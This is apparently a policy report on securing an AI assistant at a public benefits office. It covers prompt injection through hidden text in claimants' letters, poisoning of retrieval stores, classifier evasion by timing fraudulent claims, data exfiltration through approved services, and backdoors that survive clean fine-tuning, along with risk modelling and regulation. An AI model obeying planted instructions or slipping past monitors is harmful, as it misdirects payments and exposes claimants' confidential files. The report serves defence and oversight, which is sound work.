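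Claimants can already add text to the benefits office's case store, because the office files their letters there. If the assistant searches old letters for similar cases, one planted letter could affect other people's claims for months. The office can prevent this by keeping official guidance in a separate store and having the assistant take rules only from there. CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), guidance from the council that oversees Brazil's courts, recommends checking where retrieved documents come from and whether they are intact and up to date. Such checks delay updates, so the assistant may apply last month's income limit while a new one waits for review. Once staff find a planted document, they can delete it.

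### Evading a classifier

An attacker can mislead a predictive model without giving it any instructions. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input just enough for a classifier to misjudge it. Suppose a fraud detector flags every claim that scores above 0.70, and a recent change of bank account adds 0.05 to the score. A false claim filed soon after such a change scores 0.72. If the fraudster waits until the change no longer counts as recent, the same claim scores 0.67 and is not flagged. Malware writers can similarly change features that a detector relies on while keeping the program's harmful function.

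Evasion is easier when attackers can see the model's scores and try again, so hiding the scores helps against both evasion and model extraction. The office can also review a random sample of claims that the model did not flag. Reviewing 1% of 100,000 claims would add 1,000 reviews, most of them of honest people.

### Designing for an injection that succeeds

The office can't guarantee that a model will ignore hidden instructions, so it has to limit what happens when the model obeys one. Thapa and colleagues call this "bounded deployment", in which designers restrict an AI system's authority, its connections and the damage it can do.

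The first restriction is least privilege, which means giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The claimant has no right to see anyone else's file, so an assistant reading her letter shouldn't be able to open one either. An ordinary program can enforce this by looking up her reference number and giving the model only her file. This makes the assistant less useful, because it can't detect that her partner has reported a different income on another claim. A caseworker has to make that comparison.

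The office can also keep the letter away from the component that acts. One model, with no tools, reads the letter and fills in a form with fields such as the new weekly hours and the date of the change. An ordinary program checks that the hours are a number between 0 and 100 and that the date is valid. A second component, which never receives the letter, uses the form to look up the file and prepare the draft. A hidden instruction might still make the first model enter the wrong hours, but the claimant could have lied about her hours anyway. The instruction can't make the second component change a bank account, because the form has no field for that.

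The disadvantage is that letters contain information the form has no field for. If the claimant mentions that her landlord is evicting her, the office may miss it unless a caseworker reads the original letter. A free-text field for "anything else" would capture the eviction but would also let hidden instructions reach the second component.

CNJ recommends a separate program that prepares documents before they reach the AI application. The program records features such as font size, colour and position on the page, separates ordinary visible text from suspicious text, and keeps the suspicious text as evidence. It would catch the white line in the claimant's PDF but not an instruction in plain view that reads like part of the letter. It would probably also flag some innocent documents, such as faint scans, which staff would have to check.

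Filters on the assistant's output work best when the office can specify exactly what is forbidden. CNJ gives the example of a tool that should only summarise cases but produces the words of a judgment, such as "I convict". A program can block that phrase or a password, but it can't reliably detect a fluent, apparently neutral summary that leaves out one party's best argument because of a hidden instruction.

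### Human approval when drafts pile up

A caseworker at the benefits office approves every draft, which should stop a hidden instruction from changing a payment directly. If the assistant writes 10,000 drafts a day and each takes three minutes to check, the work takes 500 hours, or about 71 people working seven hours each. Managers would be tempted to cut the time to 30 seconds a draft, which needs only about 12 people but leaves no time to open the payslips.

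Checking is harder still because manipulated drafts are rare. If one draft in 10,000 has been manipulated, each of the 71 caseworkers will see one about every 71 working days. The rest of the time, approving a draft without much scrutiny does no visible harm. CNJ warns that human review can become "merely formal" where volumes are high. It says that reviewers need to see the sources behind an answer and any suspicious passages, and recommends training them to recognise manipulated output.

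The office can concentrate its checks on consequential steps. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 drafts change a payment or a bank account. Checking those for three minutes each takes 25 hours, a day's work for about four people, so the office could spend much longer on each one. An ordinary program should pick out these drafts by comparing the proposed record with the existing one. If the model made the selection, a hidden instruction could cause it to label a large change as routine. Concentrating checks this way would make claimants whose payments change wait longer, and a draft that wrongly leaves a payment unchanged would get less scrutiny.

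### Outgoing connections and logs

Limits on outgoing connections stop a compromised assistant from sending data away. The benefits office could block the assistant's internet access and show its answers as plain text, with no images or links that load automatically. Staff would then have to look up employers on the public company register themselves. Allowing only approved sites would let the assistant keep doing some lookups, but in EchoLeak, data left through an approved service. Before approving a site, the office needs to check whether it forwards requests to other addresses.

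These limits must also apply where the model runs. In the ShadowLeak tests, the data left from the AI company's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that monitoring the user's browser or the organisation's computers might never detect the theft. An office that uses a hosted assistant has to either rely on the supplier to restrict connections or switch off web access in the product.

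Logs can reveal attempted attacks and help staff find affected claims, though they don't block an attack. Attackers usually need to refine an injection, so David C suggests watching for failed attempts to use tools. If an assistant that reads letters tries to open 40 other files and the system blocks each attempt, staff have a warning before anything leaks. CNJ recommends keeping the source document, the input and output, and the versions of the model and its instructions, so that investigators can rerun the case under controlled conditions.

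A full log of the assistant's work is another large store of confidential data. It contains details of the same illnesses and debts as the case files, so the office has to protect it as carefully and decide when to delete it. Somebody also has to look at the alerts. Logs are harder to interpret when several agents work together, because one agent can start others. FDD warns that it may then be difficult to tell which agent took an action.

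An agency can introduce these measures in stages. CNJ thinks that introducing them all at once could strain courts' budgets and lead courts to comply in their paperwork but not in practice. It recommends starting with systems that use generative AI to process outside documents, as the benefits office's assistant does.

### Staff who use unapproved AI tools

None of these restrictions apply when a caseworker pastes a letter into a personal chatbot account. The letter goes to a company that may have no contract with the office, and the office has no log of what the chatbot received or answered. If the letter contains a hidden instruction, the chatbot may follow it, and the caseworker may copy the result into the case system as her own work.

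Surveys show that unapproved use of AI tools is common, but their estimates vary. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) cites a report in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not sanctioned. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% of UK employees have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and 51% do so every week. An executive at the software company Rocket Software, quoted by Professional Security, said that almost half of employees use unapproved tools and that a third have shared company research or datasets with them.

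The 27% figure is the most relevant to a public agency because it covers government staff. It may be too low, since people don't always admit to breaking rules. Microsoft's figures cover the whole workforce, and the company sells an approved alternative. None of these percentages measures how much confidential data left, because a caseworker who asks a chatbot to correct a meeting invitation counts the same as one who uploads a hundred case files.

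The NCSC says shadow AI can arise when security policies don't meet business needs and staff adopt new services before their employer has assessed them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. Blocking chatbot websites on office computers stops the easiest route, but a caseworker can still photograph a letter with her own phone and upload it to a chatbot. Staff have less reason to do this if they have an approved tool that does the job.

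If the approved assistant can open only one file and can't search the web, and each draft takes a day to get approved, some caseworkers will go back to their personal accounts, where the office has no control. Before adding a security restriction, the office should ask caseworkers which tasks it would prevent, and provide another safe way to do the ones they need most.

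## Estimating the risk of an AI deployment from attack data

An official deciding whether a benefits office should use an AI assistant needs to estimate how often the assistant will lead to harm and how bad that harm will be. National attack counts provide neither estimate. Taiwan's 2.63 million attempts a day show that anything connected to the internet attracts hostile traffic, but the office's website would attract it even without AI.

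### A simple model

An attacker can harm the office through its AI system by breaking into the network, by compromising a model or package that the office installs, or by hiding instructions in a letter. Adding these together gives the average number of harmful events a year:

rate of harm = (rate of serious intrusions × chance the intruder reaches the AI system × chance of harm before detection) + rate of supply-chain compromise + rate of harmful prompt injection

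If the events are independent and happen at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a year is:

P = 1 − exp(−rate)

The inputs below are assumptions, chosen to show how the model works. The office suffers a serious intrusion once in 20 years (0.05 a year). One intruder in five reaches the assistant (0.2), and half of those do harm before anyone detects them (0.5). A supply-chain compromise harms the office once a century (0.01), and a prompt injection does so once a decade (0.10). Then:

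0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005

0.005 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.115

P = 1 − exp(−0.115) ≈ 10.9%

| Scenario | Harmful events a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 0.115 | 10.9% |
| Serious intrusions double | 0.120 | 11.3% |
| The assistant can't change records | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| Both changes | 0.030 | 3.0% |

The third row assumes that removing the assistant's ability to change records cuts harmful injections from 0.10 a year to 0.01. Some risk remains because a hidden instruction could still produce a misleading draft. With these inputs, this design decision, which the office can make itself, affects the estimated risk much more than a doubling of serious intrusions does.

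That result depends heavily on the figure of 0.10 for prompt injection. The figure would be correct if, for example, 20 letters a year contained hidden instructions, the model followed the instructions in 5% of them, and caseworkers missed 10% of the resulting drafts. If 100 such letters arrived instead, the injection rate would be 0.5 and the yearly chance of harm 40%.

The office can measure two of these three inputs by feeding test letters to the model and putting manipulated drafts in caseworkers' queues. If the model ignores the hidden instruction in 100 out of 100 tests, its true failure rate on letters of that kind could still be as high as about 3%. An attacker may also use wording the tests did not include. The number of hostile letters is harder to know because staff can only count the ones they find.

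### How severity changes the ranking

The model treats one misdirected payment and the theft of every case file as a single harmful event each. To compare them, the official can multiply each rate by an average loss. Suppose a harmful injection costs £2,000, a supply-chain compromise £1 million and an intrusion £5 million:

- prompt injection: 0.10 × £2,000 = £200 a year
- supply-chain compromise: 0.01 × £1 million = £10,000 a year
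- intrusion: 0.005 × £5 million = £25,000 a year

Intrusion now accounts for 71% of the expected loss, and prompt injection for less than 1%. Doubling the intrusion rate would add £25,000 a year, while removing the assistant's power to change records would save only £180. But if one hidden instruction could redirect 1,000 claims, the expected loss from injection would be £200,000 a year. The official therefore needs to know both how often the assistant might obey an attacker and how many records it can change.

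Some harm also has no obvious price. A wrongly refused claim may save the office money while the claimant falls behind on her rent.

### Shared suppliers and correlated failure

The formula assumes that one harmful event doesn't make another more likely. Prompt injections could easily break that assumption, because claimants can copy a template that works. If harmful injections came in bursts of ten, the same average of 0.10 harmful injections a year would mean one burst a century. The office's yearly chance of any harm would fall from 10.9% to 2.5%, but a year with a burst would bring ten harmful injections.

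The factors in the intrusion term can also be linked. Suppose half of all intruders are skilled, with a 40% chance of reaching the assistant and a 90% chance of doing harm before detection. The other half never reach the assistant, and staff catch 90% of them before they do harm. The averages are still 20% and 50%, which multiply to 10%, but the true chance that an intruder does harm through the assistant is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 18%.

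Shared suppliers have the largest effect on a country's overall risk. If 100 benefits offices each have a 1% chance of a supply-chain compromise in a year and all use different suppliers, the chance that ten or more are compromised in the same year is roughly one in ten million. If they all use one model and a compromise of it reaches every office, that chance is 1%, about 100,000 times higher. Thapa and colleagues call this common-mode risk. A shared cloud account or control system can have the same effect on the intrusion term.

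Each office's own risk is 1% in both cases, so an individual office has little reason to notice the problem. A ministry has to separate the risks that offices share from those they don't. If 0.6 percentage points of that 1% came from the shared model and the rest from each office's own plug-ins, the ministry should plan for a 0.6% yearly chance of losing all 100 assistants at once.

### Whether national counts are any use

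There is a reasonable case for ignoring national attack counts altogether. They consist mostly of scans and blocked logins, and the sensors that record these don't detect hidden instructions in a letter. Attempts against Taiwan rose by 6% in 2025. If serious intrusions at the benefits office rose by the same proportion, its yearly chance of harm would rise from 10.86% to 10.89%. Intruders also threaten the case files whether or not the office uses AI, so a high count is a weak reason to reject the assistant.

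But ordinary intrusions are relevant to AI systems. IBM (2026) found that the most common causes of breaches of AI models and applications were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud accounts (27%). An agency that ignored data on these weaknesses would miss much of the risk to its AI.

Forecasters usually start from how often something happens to similar organisations and then adjust for the case at hand, which is the argument for treating national counts as the best baseline available. A national count can suggest a rough intrusion rate, but only once someone supplies the number of organisations that could have had an incident. Britain's NCSC handled 337 incidents in the year to August 2026, some of which were not intrusions. That is 0.034 incidents per organisation if 10,000 organisations could have had one, or 0.0034 if 100,000 could have.

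Attempt counts depend too much on the sensors to provide even that, but they can be a reason to revisit an estimate. Attempts against Taiwan's energy sector rose about tenfold in 2025. If an energy company started from the benefits office's inputs and assumed that serious intrusions had risen by the same factor, its estimated yearly chance of harm would rise from 10.9% to 14.8%. The company should first check whether new sensors explain the rise in attempts.

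### Incidents per organisation and detection times

Dividing the number of serious incidents by the number of organisations required to report them would give a much better estimate of the intrusion rate. The United States may soon be able to do this. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), CISA has proposed a rule that would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). If those organisations reported 15,800 serious intrusions in a year, the average rate would be the 0.05 assumed above.

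The rule is not yet in force. CISA published the proposal in April 2024, missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). It is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Organisations would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

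Detection times would improve the estimate of how often an intruder does harm before being caught. The organisations in IBM's survey took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Suppose an intruder who has reached the assistant takes 30 days on average to do harm, with the same chance each day until they do. The chance of harm within d days is then 1 − exp(−d/30). This is 21% if the intruder is detected after a week and 99.8% if detection takes 183 days.

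The assumed 50% corresponds to detection after about three weeks. An office that takes 183 days to detect an intrusion should use nearly 100%, which has the same effect on the model as doubling the intrusion rate. Few offices know their own detection time, but they can estimate it with test intrusions. The survey average is only a rough substitute, because a few very long breaches can raise it and it leaves out undiscovered breaches.

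### IBM's survey of breached organisations

The official would also want to know what share of incidents affected AI systems. The best recent evidence comes from the same IBM survey, for which the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, studied 602 organisations in 16 countries that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the work and analysed the results. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, 21% of the organisations reported a breach of AI models or applications. In the previous edition, the first to study AI security, the share was 13% (IBM, 2025).

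That 21% is about 126 organisations, and it is a share of breach victims only. If 10% of all organisations have a breach each year, the survey implies that a typical organisation's yearly chance of an AI breach is about 2%, or about 0.4% if only 2% of organisations have a breach.

The official also shouldn't use the 21% as the chance that an intruder reaches the AI system, although it is close to the 20% assumed in the model. The survey figure includes prompt injection, which the model counts separately, so using it would count some harm twice. The rise from 13% to 21% could reflect wider use of AI, so it doesn't show that AI systems became easier to breach. If the share of organisations using AI grew by about 60% between the two surveys, each system could be as safe as before.

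IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls on their AI. But only 40% of all organisations in the survey reported using access controls on AI models and data. Together, these figures suggest that about 32% of organisations without controls had an AI breach, compared with about 4% of those with them. The true gap may be smaller, because the two questions may define controls differently and an organisation that has just had a breach is more likely to call its controls inadequate.

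IBM puts the average cost of a prompt injection breach at $5.89 million, but that figure is a poor measure of severity for a benefits office. Across all the breaches in the survey, 63% of the cost came from detection, escalation and lost business, and a benefits office doesn't lose business because its claimants can't go elsewhere. IBM's headline finding, that one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled, is about the tools attackers used, so it isn't used in this estimate.

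### What reporting forms ask

A national authority could collect a better figure by asking every victim whether an incident affected an AI system. CISA introduced a more detailed incident form on 9 November 2026. It records whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and describes attackers' methods using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

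An earlier CISA draft, *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set*, lists six broad types of incident, none of which mentions AI. An office reporting poisoned training data would probably choose "Other". An office reporting a stolen model could tick "Trade Secrets" in the section on lost information, but that category would also include stolen recipes and blueprints. The live form may differ from the draft, and the detailed lists under each type could include AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends extending ATT&CK to cover attacks on model weights, training pipelines and the systems that run models.

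For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. A state benefits office, for example, can choose whether to report, so even a perfect form would not capture every incident.

Under the general test in the proposed CIRCIA rule, as National Law Review describes it, a reportable incident must actually jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, and the consequences must be substantial. A break-in that copied a model fine-tuned on case files could qualify as a loss of confidentiality, and poisoned training data as a loss of integrity if it caused enough damage. Distillation through ordinary customer accounts is harder to fit under the test, because the developer built the service to answer queries.

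An organisation might therefore have to report a poisoned model even if the rule never mentions poisoning. But CISA couldn't easily count such reports unless the form had a category for them. It could still add one, because it plans to use a different form for CIRCIA, according to its *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*.

The US form doesn't show what the reporting rules are in the EU or the UK. Officials there can ask their own authority how it would record a stolen adapter, a poisoned training set and a hidden instruction that exposed a case file. If it would record all three as "other" or "data breach", it can't produce the missing figure either.

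A new category would still miss attacks that victims don't recognise. A caseworker may correct a manipulated draft and assume the model made an ordinary mistake. A supplier that does recognise an attack may keep quiet because it fears lawsuits or has promised its customers confidentiality. *AI Security Priorities* suggests legal protection for organisations that share information in good faith. It also suggests reporting near misses.

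### AI-incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents only partly fill the gap. Some have suitable categories, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces a taxonomy with separate entries for data poisoning, model theft and compromised models. But the databases hold only what someone has published or volunteered. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both draw on news articles, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). They lack activity logs and details of the systems involved, so an analyst usually can't work out how an attack succeeded.

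They also use "incident" much more broadly than a security team would. The AI Incident Database includes any alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. Another database, AIAAIC, lists smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and industrial waste from a Microsoft one. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) argues that these are not AI incidents, since no AI application caused them.

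The OECD's monitor classes a global statistic as one AI incident. The entry, *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations*, reports that organisations worldwide faced 1,968 cyber-attacks a week in 2025, up 70% since 2023. The figure must be an average per organisation, because sensors in Taiwan alone log more than that in two minutes. It works out at about 102,000 attacks a year for each organisation.

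According to the entry's explanation, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, attackers used AI and caused harm. The explanation identifies no victim and no attack on an AI system. An official who counted entries under "digital security" would give this one the same weight as a confirmed theft of case files. The OECD cautions that the monitor's content does not represent its official views.

Even with better definitions, it would be unclear how to count harm that one model causes in many places. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists this problem as unresolved. If a compromised model wrongly refused 50 claims at each of 100 benefits offices, a database could record one incident, 100 or 5,000. To estimate the risk to one office, an official needs to know how many offices used the model and that 100 of them were affected. A ministry planning for failures that affect many offices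 at once needs to know that the wrongful refusals had a single cause.

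## Defences available to public agencies

Most official guidance on securing AI is advisory, and much of it describes work that only a supplier can do. A benefits office buying an AI assistant therefore has the most influence over that work before it signs the contract.

### Inventory and contract terms

The office first needs an inventory of the models, datasets, packages, connectors and accounts the service will use, and of every company that will handle its data. Its IT staff can list what the office already runs, but only the supplier knows what is inside the product. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* advises buyers to require a bill of materials for both the software and the AI. This is the New Zealand edition of guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) revised in March with agencies from seven other countries.

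The office's contracts team then has to turn this into written duties. The guidance recommends that contracts set security requirements and divide responsibilities, and that suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents as soon as they discover them. The contract should also define "incident". If it covers only "data breaches", a supplier might not report a poisoned dataset or a hidden instruction that changed a draft. The office also needs notice before the supplier changes the model, because tests of the old version are weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

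*AI Data Security* (2025), a joint information sheet by the NSA and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that buyers strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that a model's training data contains no known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this a lot, because a supplier that has never checked for poisoned data can honestly sign. The sheet also recommends that suppliers ideally describe how they filter their data and provide test results, which would give an agency more information than the certificate does.

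A small office has little power to negotiate with a company that sells the same model to thousands of customers. A ministry can negotiate once for all its offices, but they may then all use the same supplier and fail at the same time. In the United States, standards may eventually set some of the terms that agencies would otherwise have to negotiate. NIST has drafted a security analysis for AI data centres, SP 800-239, which divides responsibility among the operators, their tenants and the owners of the models. The comment period closed in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the final version will probably be incorporated into procurement requirements, as earlier NIST publications were.

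### Data checks and isolated testing

If the office fine-tunes a model, the staff who manage its records have to protect the training set. The joint sheet recommends signing the original data, having each person sign any change they make, and stopping the training run if the database fails its certificate check. These measures would expose an insider who altered 90 past decisions after the review, but not a caseworker who approved 90 bad claims in the normal way, because those records would carry valid signatures. The sheet also recommends fresh checks whenever new data or user feedback enters the model, so the office should review approved drafts before training on them.

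Some of the sheet's advice is weak against backdoors. It suggests adding clean data until the model "forgets" the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. But Souly and colleagues later tested small numbers of poisoned examples and found that a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data made little difference. The sheet also says that an abrupt change in a model's performance points to an attack, while a slow one is more likely to be drift, the gradual mismatch between a model and changing data. But a backdoored model may show neither change until somebody uses the trigger.

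The sheet advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data thoroughly to avoid it for now. The office can easily follow this advice when it fine-tunes a model, but the company that made the base model has almost certainly trained on such data already. The sheet describes filtering at that scale as a "best-effort endeavor".

The office's technical staff, or a contractor if it has none, should test the model in isolation before connecting it to anything. The supply-chain guidance recommends that organisations quarantine outside data on dedicated systems and scan it before bringing it in. It also recommends file formats that cannot run code, which it says rarely have significant downsides. It further suggests training several models on different data and comparing their answers. Most benefits offices could not do this, and the guidance says it may not be practical for lower-risk uses.

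The European baseline standard, ETSI EN 304 223 (version 2.1.1, December 2025), helps settle who does what. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, with separate requirements for developers, system operators and data custodians. The benefits office would usually be the operator and the custodian of its case files, and it would also be a developer if it built its own model. Following the standard is voluntary, but a buyer can require it by contract.

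### A restricted launch

CISA released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May 2026 with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance covers risks from attackers and from an agent's own behaviour (NCSC-NZ, *Joint Guidance*). It recommends building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks (A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*).

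The benefits office could begin with 20 caseworkers and an assistant that only summarises letters. If that goes well, the assistant could draft decisions on one claim at a time, and later file the drafts in the case system. A senior manager should approve each step, using conditions the office wrote down before launch. The supplier shouldn't make this decision, because suppliers usually earn more from wider use.

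The security team then has to monitor both the network and the assistant. CISA's alert of 30 November recommends keeping logs on a separate platform that intruders can't alter, and watching for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic, according to MeriTalk. These signs would help the office catch an intruder, but a hidden instruction that only changes the wording of a draft would produce none of them. The office therefore also has to compare a sample of drafts with the original letters. According to the joint sheet, an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, so a summary of a doctor's note needs the same protection as the note.

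NIST's cyber profile for AI is meant to organise this sort of work under the framework many agencies already use for cybersecurity, but it isn't finished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) came out as a preliminary draft in December 2025. NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May 2026 and was still reviewing comments in mid-November. NIST's page for the profile is now called *Cyber SI Profile* because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". An agency can use the draft as a checklist, but shouldn't write its exact wording into a multi-year contract.

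### Responding to an incident

CISA's alert advises organisations to name the people authorised to contain an attack, rehearse their plans and make sure that staff can preserve evidence quickly. An office with an AI assistant can also prepare a way to disconnect the assistant while keeping the case system running, so that a duty officer can act overnight without stopping anyone's payments.

Suppose a caseworker discovers a hidden instruction in a claimant's letter three working days after it arrived. The duty officer suspends the assistant's account. Technical staff save the letter, the logs and the exact versions of the model and its instructions. Caseworkers then recheck the drafts written since the letter arrived, starting with those that changed a payment or a bank account. At the 500 drafts a day assumed earlier, there would be 1,500 to recheck. At three minutes each, this would take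 75 hours, or a day's work for 11 people. If nobody had noticed the instruction for a month, finishing in a day would take about 75 people.

The office can fix some of the damage itself by restoring records and contacting claimants. But if the model has a backdoor, the supplier has to replace the model, and the office needs to know which earlier version is safe.

Official guidance on responding to AI incidents is still at an early stage. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main publication on incident response, with a part on cyber incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes a NIST workshop report warning that existing response methods "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. One reason is that a technically secure system can still do harm by making a wrong decision.

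On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being told to. The practices cover the training and evaluation of advanced AI, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). They are therefore more useful to an AI company than to a public agency such as a benefits office.

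### Working without the assistant

An office that loses its assistant needs people who can do the work by hand. Suppose a caseworker takes three minutes to check a draft but 20 minutes to decide a claim without one. With the assistant, 71 caseworkers can handle 10,000 letters a day. Without it, they can handle about 1,490, and after a five-day week the office has a backlog of about 42,500 letters.

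The office therefore has to settle its fallback plan before it cuts staff to match the assistant's speed. It could keep more caseworkers than it normally needs, or train people in other departments to step in. It also needs rules for which letters to handle first, such as those from claimants who have no income or are facing eviction. Repeating last month's payment while a letter waits would protect most claimants, though it would be the wrong amount for the woman whose hours fell from thirty to eighteen. Caseworkers who never decide a claim from scratch will get slower at it, so the office could switch off the assistant for a day every few months for practice.

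A contract with a second AI supplier helps an agency if one model fails, but not if both suppliers use the same cloud company and that company fails. A second supplier also can't restore lost case files, so the agency needs a copy of them that an intruder can't delete, even with an administrator's account.

Backups will matter more in Britain if the government bans ransom payments by public bodies and critical infrastructure providers. An office whose files criminals had encrypted could then recover them only from its own copies. The government announced the ban in December 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* says the measures will go into the National Security Bill. The ban would also cover payments to keep stolen data private, according to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure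 orgs* (2026).

The ban may not deter many attackers. At a RUSI workshop in early 2025, some participants said most ransomware gangs are opportunistic and don't single out the UK, which probably accounts for less than 10% of victims worldwide. Most victims also already refuse to pay. Help Net Security cites an estimate by the company Chainalysis that fewer than 30% paid in 2025.

### What the law requires

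In the United States, Binding Operational Directive 26-04 requires federal civilian agencies to repair software flaws by deadlines that depend on risk. CISA (2026) issued it on 10 June, replacing two older directives. Agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and must also look for signs that attackers have already used them. They can leave some low-risk flaws until the system's next major upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

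*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explains that the directive doesn't apply to contractors, but agencies must review their contracts with those that support or run their systems. An official told AFCEA that CISA's authority covers only federal civilian agencies, so a state benefits office isn't bound by the directive either, though CISA strongly encourages states to follow the same rules. For an AI system, the directive helps with flaws in the serving software and connectors, but no update will make a model immune to hidden instructions.

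The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still before Parliament on 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Bill would extend existing rules for sectors such as energy, water and health to medium and large managed service providers, data centres and critical suppliers. These organisations would have to notify their regulator of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours. Fines could reach £17 million or 4% of global turnover, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

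None of those categories describes a benefits department, so the Bill would mostly affect the office through its suppliers. A data centre that serves other organisations would be covered if its computing equipment has a rated load of at least 1 megawatt. The threshold is 10 megawatts for a data centre that an organisation runs only for itself, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. A department could therefore take its assistant outside the Bill's scope by moving it from a commercial data centre to its own 5-megawatt one.

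The government has added AI to the Bill during its passage. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment of 19 October would help the government investigate how AI security incidents happen, though the details will come in later regulations. A peer quoted in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* says other government amendments would create a regime for high-risk vendors and let ministers require companies to submit some technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for clearance. The clearance process could give an agency expert help with procurement but slow the purchase.

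The Netherlands has gone further by applying its Cybersecurity Act, in force since 15 August 2026, to government bodies as well as about 8,100 other organisations. They must register and report significant incidents to the Dutch cybersecurity centre, according to Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026).

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that names the attacks specific to machine learning. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their life. This includes, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, tampered model components and inputs designed to make a model err. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide whether someone qualifies for essential benefits. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work. An office might argue that this exemption covers an assistant that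 writes drafts, but the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a change in the law delayed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The cybersecurity duty falls on the provider, which is normally the supplier. However, an office that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is itself the provider.

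A harmonised standard is one that the EU has formally cited under the Act, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the duty it covers. The EU cited the first such standard, on quality management, on 14 October 2026, so following ETSI EN 304 223 gave no presumption of compliance at that date.

| Document | Latest status | Does it bind a benefits office? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AI data-security sheet | Version 1.0, May 2025 | No |
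| Allied AI supply-chain guidance | Revised March 2026 | No |
| Allied guidance on AI agents | Published May 2026 | No |
| NIST cyber profile for AI | Preliminary draft under review, November 2026 | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Version 2.1.1, December 2025 | Only through a contract |
| CISA directive 26-04 | Issued June 2026 | Only a US federal civilian agency |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament, late November 2026 | Mainly its suppliers |
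| EU AI Act, cybersecurity duty | Starts December 2027 for benefits decisions | If it is the provider of a high-risk system |

### Shared national services

National services can give an office skills it couldn't afford alone. Britain's Early Warning service is the easiest to use, since the office only has to register its internet addresses and domains and act on the alerts. The alerts can reveal an infected computer or an exposed service, but not the contents of a claimant's letter.

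Cyber Shield is more ambitious but further off, so an office choosing an assistant now shouldn't count on it. According to techUK, the NCSC will provide the core platform and data for the five-year programme, and companies will build automated defences on top. techUK was still asking the government how its members could take part.

Project DROMOS uses advanced AI models to search government code for vulnerabilities, and its pilot found hundreds of potential issues. Someone still has to confirm and fix each one. At four hours each, 300 issues would take 1,200 hours, or about eight months of one person's work. The project could find a flaw in the program that connects the office's assistant to its case store, but it wouldn't find a backdoor in a model's weights because it searches code.

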